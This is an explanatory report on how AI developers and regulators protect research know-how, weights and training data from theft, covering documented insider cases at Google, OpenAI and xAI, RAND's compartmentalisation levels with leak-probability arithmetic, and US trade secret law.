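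The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property protect the model while officials have access to it. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which could include a spy who used an AI agent to hack a laboratory, but not a researcher who memorised a recipe and left.

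In September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who called it morally binding. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should set up internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The security provisions Mascellino describes aim to stop models from breaking into other people's systems, and he mentions none against the theft of weights or research. The audits could also cover how companies protect their know-how, but only if the signatories agreed to include it.

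### Official technical guidance

NIST is preparing more detailed guidance in the form of overlays, which select controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes the project, which NIST renamed in October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The overlays are meant to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of components such as training and test data, weights and configuration settings, which means guarding data against theft as well as tampering.

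One planned volume is for AI developers. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of a different volume, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when machines will fail. NIST was due to publish the first formal drafts by the middle of the year and finish the series in 2027, but in October the project page still offered only the January outline for download.

According to the outline, NIST starts from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and matches each attack to controls that would stop it. This works well for poisoned data and stolen models, but it could easily miss a departing researcher, who doesn't attack an AI system. The preliminary list includes limits on access, protection for stored information and measures to prevent data from being smuggled out, but no controls from the personnel security family. NIST also assumes that losing the system would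 do moderate harm, which is a low starting point for a frontier developer facing foreign intelligence agencies, though it says it may reconsider.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance specifically about data. *AI Data Security* covers three risks to whether data can be trusted: compromised data suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which the data a model encounters gradually stops resembling its training data. It recommends tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes.

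The guidance also recommends encryption, access controls and secure deletion. These measures would make a curated dataset harder to steal, but the guidance offers little to protect the reasons behind the curation, which researchers discuss in meetings and messages.

The table shows which assets each of the main texts covers. Recital 115 and the G7 code both use the word "algorithms", which could include training code, but neither defines it.

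| Text | Weights | Insights and training code | Training data | Research plans | Know-how in people's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Explicit | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental | None |
| EU AI Act, recital 115 (not binding) | Explicit | Explicit, as "algorithms" | Explicit | Incidental | Incidental |
| EU Code, third draft | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Incidental | Incidental |
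| EU Code, final | Explicit | Incidental | Explicit against tampering, incidental against theft | Incidental | Incidental |
| California SB 53 | Explicit | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Explicit | Explicit, as "algorithms" | Explicit | Incidental | Incidental |
| NIST overlays, as planned | Explicit | Incidental | Explicit | Incidental | None so far |

Even the most ambitious of these texts, the third draft of the EU Code, addressed unauthorised access to assets. A researcher who invented a technique had authorised access to it and can take it to a new employer. Companies mostly rely on contracts and trade secret law in that situation.

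## Recorded leaks of code, data and research knowledge

Courts and journalists have described few thefts of know-how from AI developers in detail. Six incidents at Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are documented well enough to compare. None of the accounts mentions stolen model weights, so a developer that had committed only to protecting its weights could have experienced all six without breaking that commitment.

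### The intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from two anonymous people who knew of the incident, cited in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. The two people did not explain how OpenAI found the intrusion or how long the hacker had access.

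Executives told the staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024. The same intrusion today would not trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53, because the theft provision of that duty covers only weights.

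The incident looks like a success by a weight standard, because the barrier between the messaging systems and the model systems held, but the defenses failed to protect know-how. If the executives were right about who the hacker was, the defenses also failed against the kind of attacker that RAND's two lowest insight levels are meant to stop. The relevant measures, which start at ISL2, are protected channels for sensitive research and sharing it only with the teams that need it. Neither guarantees that nobody breaks in, but sharing research less widely limits what an intruder can learn from one break-in. An intruder can learn a lot from a forum where many researchers describe their newest work.

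After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information outside it, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. No court has tested either account. RAND's ISL2 includes both training against careless disclosure and a protected channel for reporting security problems. Staff may stop trusting that channel if a company enforces its disclosure rules harshly.

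### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The most fully documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that makes AI chips run efficiently and had permission to see confidential material about Google's systems.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, using a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors later raised the figure to more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

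This material is a borderline case under RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, which excludes computing power but includes techniques that make models cheaper to train or run. The software that coordinates the chips probably qualifies. The chip designs are less likely to, although a rival could use them for several generations of models, as it could an insight.

According to prosecutors, Google limited access to the files to employees whose jobs related to them, logged transfers, ran software to watch for data leaving the network, and compared the location of each login with the location of the employee's door badge. Analysts and automated tools reviewed the results. These controls resemble several of the measures in RAND's second and third insight levels. Prosecutors needed to show that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so their description may make the controls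 look stronger than they were.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, a Chinese start-up's offer to make him chief technology officer, or Zhisuan, another company, which he had founded in Shanghai. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google's security staff received a tip, according to The Wire China, and learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. They locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

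That was 19 months after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last of the original series. The evidence had been in Google's logs throughout, and investigators found it almost at once when they had reason to review his whole history. Google knew by 8 December that Ding had moved confidential files to a private account, but it did not do such a review then and took three more weeks to discover the rest. Investigators also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, which would have undermined the comparison of badge scans and logins.

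A 19-month delay in detecting a theft matters more for know-how than for most stolen property. If the files had contained a training recipe, and the computing needed for a given performance had kept halving every eight months, that computing would have fallen more than fivefold before Google knew of the theft. By then, a thief could have got most of the value from the recipe.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors said the trial had shown that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese state. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found evidence only that Ding had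 come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

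The US State Department took a harder line than the judge and in October imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft. Americans may no longer make significant investments in them, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

### Departing staff at xAI

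xAI alleges that Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, the day he completed a sale of shares, and tried to conceal the copying. He resigned soon afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that he sold about $7 million in shares. xAI had arranged the second sale because it wanted to keep him.

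xAI found the copying in a routine security review after he left, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. By 14 August, within three weeks of the alleged copying, its lawyers were meeting Li, and xAI says he admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his criminal defence lawyer present. The company sued him two weeks later, and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the claim as covering xAI's "entire code base". Li has denied wrongdoing. As of June 2026 the suit was still going on and no court had decided whether he took anything.

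Li had accepted a job at OpenAI but never started there. xAI sued OpenAI as well, and its complaint named a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who did join the company. According to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI accused Fraiture of downloading source code and other confidential material, but also said he had deleted the code from his own device before his first day at OpenAI. This summary deserves some caution because it comes from the opposing side, though OpenAI had little to gain from misdescribing a complaint that the judge could read.

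Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version, which focused on a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to learn about these areas, which Li understood. OpenAI had told the court that no such presentation took place. In June, Lin dismissed the case for good. She ruled that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

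xAI's case had thus moved from copied files to a conversation. A court can order someone to hand over a laptop, and Li's lawyer accepted in September 2025 that a judge would issue a restraining order against him. No order can remove what an engineer has learned about post-training.

### Staff who move without taking a file

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Judge Lin observed that xAI's original complaint pointed to eight former employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The eight included engineers and a senior finance executive. OpenAI's lawyers argued that these people had only had access to confidential information, which does not show what they did with it.

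The only figure in the litigation on movement between the two laboratories is that eight people left xAI. Nobody can say whether that was unusual without knowing how many people xAI employed, how many usually left each month and how many of the eight did research. The figure also doesn't show what the eight knew, and one person who understands an entire training recipe may take more knowledge with them than seven who each know a small part of it.

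Moving to a competitor is usually lawful. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said that hiring from a competitor is different from stealing its trade secrets, and that downloaded files alone are not enough to make the new employer liable. Much of what an engineer takes to a new job is ordinary skill that no employer owns. But a researcher also remembers which experiments failed. That knowledge saves the new employer money without anyone copying a document or perhaps even noticing.

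### How the standards fare against the incidents

RAND's 2024 levels would have helped with some of these cases as a side effect. The insider threat programme in WSL3 might have looked into Ding's second jobs, but its monitoring focuses on people who handle weights, and he took material about chips and software. The SL5 draft standard would have helped more, because an engineer could not have uploaded files from its isolated network to a personal cloud account. Its rules on foreign contacts and second jobs would have helped less, since Ding concealed both from Google and could have left them off a form.

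The insight levels have measures for every incident, but for the staff who simply moved they can do little.

| Incident | Time from taking to discovery | What is established | Insight-level measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not public | Account from two anonymous sources | ISL2: protected channels, sharing by need |
| Aschenbrenner's dismissal, 2024 | Not public | Disputed reason for dismissal; no court case | ISL2: staff training, protected reporting channel |
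| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | 19 months from the first upload | Jury verdict on theft, upheld by the trial judge and under appeal | ISL3: limits on copying and transfer, software that flags unusual behaviour; ISL4: combined review of travel and building records |
| Li at xAI, 2025 | Under three weeks | Allegation in a civil suit; Li denies wrongdoing | ISL2: exit procedures; ISL3: limits on copying and transfer |
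| Fraiture at xAI, 2025 | Not public | Allegation only | ISL2: exit procedures; ISL3: limits on copying and transfer |
| Eight moves from xAI to OpenAI | Nothing shown to have been taken | Moves not in dispute; case against OpenAI dismissed | ISL2: exit procedures; ISL3 and above: formal compartments |

The Ding case shows that the controls in the last column may not be enough to prevent a leak. Google had data-loss software, restricted access and regular review by analysts, but still missed the uploads. The file rules in RAND's ISL3 go further by blocking forbidden copies instead of only logging them. Blocking would probably have done more than additional monitoring, though it also gets in the way of engineers who copy text for ordinary reasons.

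Lawyers who advise AI companies focus much of their effort on the weeks around a resignation. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk describe several disputes in which employees allegedly took material in their final days, concealed it and went straight to a competitor. They recommend closer monitoring of valuable staff who are selling shares, interviewing or hinting at resignation, followed by log checks and sworn exit statements. This advice fits the allegations against Li well, and xAI's own review caught him quickly, but it fits Ding's case badly because he had finished the main series of uploads almost eight months before he resigned. Warning signs are also easier to recognise afterwards. At the time, xAI treated Li's share sale as a way of keeping him.

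Sworn statements can help a company in court, but they do not stop someone who is willing to lie. Ding signed one while he still had more than 500 files in a private account, and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges, among other things, that Li breached a certificate tied to the end of his employment.

### Comparison with the routes that RAND's experts feared

The experts at RAND's workshop put human intelligence at the top of their list. Most of the incidents do involve insiders, but no one has shown that a foreign intelligence service recruited or planted an employee in any of them. Ding's case comes closest, but the judge concluded that his motive was money, and his first uploads came before the emails prosecutors cited about the Chinese job offer.

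Workshop participants were also concerned about employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation. The closest case is the alleged interview presentation. A recruiter's ordinary questions could draw out much the same information as a spy's, and the court treated such questions as normal hiring practice. A laboratory that trains its staff to be wary of strangers at conferences would need to give them equally clear advice about job interviews, which they will attend without telling their employer.

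The xAI moves are consistent with the experts' concern about former employees. They cannot confirm it, because there is no evidence that secrets travelled.

The experts also ranked software suppliers high, but none of the six incidents came through one. Six cases are far too few to conclude that suppliers are a smaller danger. Controls designed around these incidents would miss routes that can expose know-how without a disloyal employee, such as a break-in at a company that prepares training data or code that a developer publishes by mistake. They would also miss hidden microphones and people reading screens over a colleague's shoulder, neither of which appears in the record.

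### Selection and the question of gain

Each incident became public because someone sued, prosecuted or talked to a journalist. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for over a year, and it might have stayed secret without the two anonymous sources. A company that loses know-how has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a state that steals it has stronger reasons, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often theft happens or which route is most common.

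The recorded cases are also skewed towards copied files. Ding and Li left traces on company systems that investigators found by reading records, but a remark at dinner or a memorised idea leaves no such record. The routes that most worried RAND's experts are the least likely to produce a court case, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence of whether leaks happen that way. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still needed 19 months and a tip to uncover the theft, so a careful thief could reasonably expect to be harder to catch.

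It is hardest to establish whether any recipient gained from the leaked material. In November 2023 Ding agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in return for capital, and that month he circulated a company document about replicating and upgrading Google's platform. He may have used what he knew to raise money. To convict him, however, prosecutors had to prove that he took the secrets, but not that Zhisuan had built a working system with them. In the xAI litigation, OpenAI denied acquiring the code, and the judge found no adequate allegation that it had.

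Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains why proof is so scarce. When a salesman takes a customer list, the rival's calls to those customers reveal the theft, and stolen manufacturing specifications can show up as a new feature in the rival's next product. A stolen training method may show up only as a somewhat better model, which the rival could have got from its own research, a published paper or more computing power. RAND's property of observability also applies to the victim, since an insight that outsiders cannot detect in the owner's product is equally hard for the owner to detect in a thief's.

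## Limiting who knows what inside a laboratory

A company may never learn that a rival is using its training method, so it can't rely on catching leaks afterwards. It can limit how much any one leak reveals by dividing its research into compartments, each open only to named people who need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organising principle of insight security. They expect that an intruder or disloyal employee who gets into one compartment will obtain only part of the company's research, and that fewer people will know enough to rebuild all of it elsewhere.

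Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartments as partly a compromise, because insights are much harder to centralise than weights. They leave the number of compartments and their boundaries to each company. A company might separate new architecture designs from methods of processing training data, or techniques that improve AI in general from those specific to dangerous capabilities. They suggest drawing boundaries where people need different access, or where the information takes a different form (code, documents or memory). Techniques that would work on many other models, or that will stay valuable for a long time, should have tighter boundaries.

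### One request at each security level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through all the levels to show how they differ. At FrontierOrg, an imaginary AI company, one team has developed a training recipe that needs much less computing than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on another team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so that her team can decide what to prioritise next.

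In a company with no security rules, a researcher messages a colleague about a training recipe. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, its settings and the analysis behind them into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it all to her laptop. A thief then needs only one of those accounts, or the laptop, and the company can't work out afterwards how many copies exist.

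At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and keeps its documents in central repositories. But any employee who can log in can open any repository, so Dr. Chen can still read the full recipe, and so can anyone who steals one employee's password. RAND titles this scenario "Current Best Practice".

Compartments begin at ISL2 as an informal habit of sharing research only with people who need it. Dr. Chen can't open the other team's repository, so she asks her manager, who asks that team's leader, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The arrangement depends on managers' judgement, and no software stops the leader from sending the whole recipe. Still, a thief who takes over Dr. Chen's account now gets only her own team's material and whatever others have shared with her.

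At ISL3, the company gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. In the scenario, ALPINE stands for the training recipe and SUMMIT for data curation. The company also treats the meanings of the codewords as sensitive. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement for their own compartment, and software enforces the boundaries, with a login system that admits only people on the compartment's list.

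Dr. Chen never sees an ALPINE document at this level. The compartment's owner authorises a transfer, an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques and settings, and the summary goes through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. One such alert means little, but an employee who asked one compartment after another for material would trigger a series of them.

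ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys. Two authorised ALPINE staff must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. The operating system labels every document she writes using the summary and applies the summary's export restrictions to it. Independent testers try to cross each boundary between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see ISL4 as the main structural defence against an employee planted by a foreign state, who would be hard to detect but could reach only one area of research.

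At ISL5, the two groups work in separate, isolated buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may handle details such as who is asking, but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then take it on removable media to a designated handover point, with two people required to be present, and wipe the media afterwards.

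RAND overstates the protection at ISL4 when it concludes that an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server would learn nothing about ALPINE, because those servers hold the summary. If the summary reveals that the recipe works much better when the data contain a lot of computer code, a rival who steals it learns something about where to look. The same is true at ISL5. Compartments can limit a thief to information that has legitimately crossed the boundary, but Dr. Chen's team needs some information to cross in order to do its work.

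Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell the story mainly from the attacker's side. They don't estimate how long Dr. Chen waits at each level or say whether the summary was good enough for her decision.

### How much a split secret is worth

Security specialists value compartments because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. This example assumes that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, whether on purpose, by accident or through a hacked account, and that leaks are independent of one another. The 0.5 percent is only illustrative, since recorded cases are too few and too selective to give a real rate. If *n* people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it within the year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

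If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 92 percent with 500 people and 9.5 percent with 20. If the company splits the secret into four parts and gives each part to a separate group of 20, all four groups have to leak before a thief has everything. The chance of that is 0.095 to the fourth power, or about 0.008 percent.

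Most of the practical gain comes from shortening the list of people with access, which a company can do at ISL2 without special technology. The gain also doesn't depend on the exact leak rate. If each person were ten times less likely to leak, the chance of a leak would be 22 percent with 500 people and 1 percent with 20.

Splitting the secret makes a partial leak more likely. Eighty people now know some part of it, so the chance that at least one part leaks in a year is 33 percent, compared with 9.5 percent when 20 people knew everything. In exchange, a total loss becomes very unlikely. This is a good tradeoff for a recipe made of many interlocking settings, where one part may be of little use alone. Splitting doesn't protect an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism, which is too compact to divide.

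The risk of leaks also grows over time. If the same four groups held the secret for five years, each would have a 39 percent chance of leaking its part, and the chance of all four parts leaking would rise to 2.4 percent. Many recipes will be obsolete by then, but a research direction that a company pursues for years may not be.

### Managers, shared tools and coordinated attacks

The figure of 0.008 percent depends on the four groups having nothing in common, but in practice they share managers, software and adversaries. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

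| Who knows the recipe | Chance that all of it leaks in a year |
|---|---|
| 500 people know everything | 92% |
| 20 people know everything | 9.5% |
| Four separate groups of 20 know one part each | 0.008% |
| Four groups, and a thief can work out the last part from any three | 0.3% |
| Four groups, and one director knows all four parts | 0.5% |
| Four groups, and an attacker sometimes targets all of them at once | 0.6% |
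| Four groups, and one shared system holds all four parts | 2.0% |
| Four groups, and five managers know all four parts | 2.5% |

Somebody has to decide how the parts of the recipe fit together, and that person usually knows all of them. One such manager, with the same 0.5 percent chance of leaking, raises the risk about sixtyfold, and five raise it about three hundredfold. Dividing the recipe into a fifth part would then make almost no difference, so the company would do better to concentrate on protecting the managers.

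At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, but a researcher who transfers between them still remembers what they learned in the first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose keeping transfers rare and, where appropriate, adding a cooling-off period. The cooling-off period only delays the point at which one person knows secrets from both compartments.

Shared tools create a similar problem. The figure in the table assumes that intruders have a 2 percent chance each year of breaking into a system that holds all four parts, such as a file server or chat platform. The OpenAI staff forum breached in 2023, as described in The Star, was a shared system of this kind. For this reason, RAND recommends that companies at ISL4 minimise or eliminate databases, file systems and services shared between sensitive compartments.

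AI assistants are also shared tools, and they are harder to divide. Intelligence agencies, which share secrets only with people who need them, face the same problem. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) called it a "Catch-22", since an assistant can't do its job without reading more than it should. A laboratory that gives each compartment its own assistant avoids leaks through a shared one but loses much of the benefit, including the chance of the assistant noticing a connection between two teams' results.

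The calculation also assumed that leaks happen by chance, but a state that wants the recipe will go after every group that holds part of it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of such a campaign, and that it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding against each group. Suppose also that the risk in years without a campaign is low enough to keep each group's overall chance of leaking at 9.5 percent. The chance of losing the whole recipe is still about 75 times higher than if the groups' leaks were independent. A flaw in software that every group uses, or a compromised hardware supplier, could have a similar effect.

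Even the worst of these cases is well below the 9.5 percent for 20 people who know everything, so compartments help considerably. But a company that counts its compartments but not the people and systems that span them will greatly overestimate its security. Need-to-know rules can also be too broad. Google's let one engineer, Linwei Ding, reach files on both chips and networking.

### What compartments cost researchers

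Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on belonging to two top compartments particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. For example, a laboratory that kept model design and training data in separate compartments would probably have found it harder to discover the Chinchilla result, which concerned the best balance between model size and the amount of data.

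The number of pairs of teams that might need something from each other also grows faster than the number of compartments, from six pairs with four compartments to 45 with ten. Each exchange at ISL3 or above requires someone to write a summary for a colleague whose problem they may not fully understand. Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments, because a list of failures is sensitive.

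The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual historical comparison. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted on strictly compartmentalising information, and most workers at its uranium plants did not know what they were making. At the Los Alamos laboratory, however, J. Robert Oppenheimer won the scientists more freedom to discuss the whole problem with one another. Some people now propose an AI programme on the same scale, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the debate has mostly been about whether to have one, with less attention to the security and staff it would need.

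Two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Tighter limits on who knew what inside the laboratory might have reduced what each man could pass on, though Fuchs worked on the central design and would have needed to know much of it anyway.

The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that his group at Los Alamos, which ran calculations on punched-card machines, solved three problems in nine months without knowing the purpose of the work, and nine problems in three months after he got permission to tell them. He also recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant had stored material in ways that risked a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had told them it was possible. These are one participant's recollections, and the group also improved its methods during that period,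 so secrecy can't explain the whole ninefold difference in speed. But the Oak Ridge story suggests that people may create dangers when they don't know what they are working with.

More systematic evidence comes from the economist Daniel Gross, who studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept the technology out of public view but also reduced later invention that built on it. His study concerns secrecy towards outsiders rather than between colleagues at the same company. It supports the general point that researchers build less on what they can't see, but it doesn't measure how much compartments would slow an AI laboratory.

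### What laboratories are reported to do

OpenAI has used "tenting", a system in which staff can see or discuss a project only after the company has formally admitted them to it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the tents separated code, data and conversations between teams, and that OpenAI applied them to o1, its first reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff could discuss o1, codenamed Strawberry, only with colleagues who also had access. The two reports may amount to one source, since they describe much the same measures and The Decoder credits the Financial Times.

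Formal admission and a codename resemble ISL3 measures, but none of the reports describes logged transfers or separate non-disclosure agreements. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI was already stricter on some projects than the scenario RAND calls current best practice. The reports don't establish how much ordinary work, such as filtering data, takes place inside a tent. For o1, protection of the basic idea also ended when OpenAI released the model.

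OpenAI's tents are also the best available evidence of the drawbacks of limiting who knows what at a working AI laboratory. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the system walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it gives no figure for the slowdown.

Laboratories also restrict what their staff tell outsiders. In October, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had let go two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI. The decision is hard to judge without knowing what they shared. But outside testers depend on laboratory staff for information, and other employees may now be more cautious about giving it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling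 the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London with legally binding limits on what employees may say.

Companies also control what they publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. At the rate of progress RAND cites, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by about 40 percent in that time. A short delay can therefore preserve a useful lead, but it doesn't change how many people inside the company know the result.

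In the most prominent recent case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. The headline of *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) refers to restricted access to "cryptographic research", but the companies' statement describes restricting access only to these findings.

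A weakness in cryptography is a compact piece of knowledge that a company wants few people to have, but it falls outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight because it doesn't improve an AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose how many employees have access or how they enforce the restriction, so outsiders can't match the restriction to one of RAND's levels.

The case also shows two limits of compartments. First, two companies found weaknesses separately, and neither could have used an access list to stop the other from looking. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Second, the two laboratories disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Governments and companies need this information to protect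 themselves, but attackers can also use it to work out roughly where to search.

The other limit is that models may be able to rediscover what a company keeps secret. RAND's compartments are designed to protect knowledge in documents, systems and people's memories by controlling who has access to them. But if a model helped to find a weakness, an employee outside the restricted group might find it again by giving the same model a similar task. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards on their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A laboratory whose models can rediscover its secrets has to control what staff ask the models to do, as well as which files they can open.

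## How trade secret, export control and secrecy law protect knowledge

Once a researcher resigns, access lists and approval rules no longer bind them, and the company depends on the law. Three bodies of American law already cover knowledge separately from the files that contain it. Trade secret law protects information that a company chooses to keep secret. Export control restricts the transfer of listed technology to foreigners. Classification protects the government's own secrets and some nuclear knowledge that the government did not produce.

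| | Trade secret law | Export control | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Valuable information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret | Technology on a government list, and some unlisted technology for dangerous users or uses | Information the government owns, produces or controls; nuclear weapons data from any source |
| Marking | No official mark | A code from the list, which the exporter looks up itself | A level on every page and paragraph |
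| Who may receive it | Anyone the owner trusts, usually under an agreement | Depends on the country and the person's nationality | People with a clearance and a need to know, nearly all US citizens |
| What the holder must do | Take reasonable measures | Get a licence where the list requires one, and keep records | Use approved buildings, train staff, report incidents, accept inspections |
| How breaches come to light | The owner investigates | Exporters report themselves, or the government investigates | Inspections, compulsory reports and criminal investigators |
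| Penalties | Damages and court orders; up to 10 years in prison, or 15 for espionage | Up to 20 years in prison; civil fines without proof of intent | Loss of clearance; 10 years or more in prison |

### What makes information a trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, makes theft of trade secrets a federal crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. Both laws use the same definition of a trade secret, which covers almost any business, scientific or engineering information, including methods and techniques, written down or not. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

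Algorithmic insights, training code, research plans and the commissioned datasets that RAND leaves out of its insight levels can all meet this definition. Failed experiments can qualify too. The drafters of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gave the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work.

The federal statute does not list reasonable measures. Courts weigh the precautions against the value of the secret and the burden of guarding it more closely. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had lent drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers without insisting on getting them back. A lower court had thrown the case out for that reason. Judge Richard Posner revived it, partly because tighter limits on the drawings would have made it harder for Rockwell's engineers and suppliers to do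 their work. In a 1970 case, a rival's photographers had flown over a chemical plant that DuPont was building, and the court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the unfinished plant.

Trade secret law therefore requires much less than RAND's upper levels. A company at ISL2 would probably satisfy most judges, and a company would not lose its case just because it had taken no precautions against hidden microphones. A detailed public standard could change this, because a defendant could point to measures the company had skipped. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer a vague standard.

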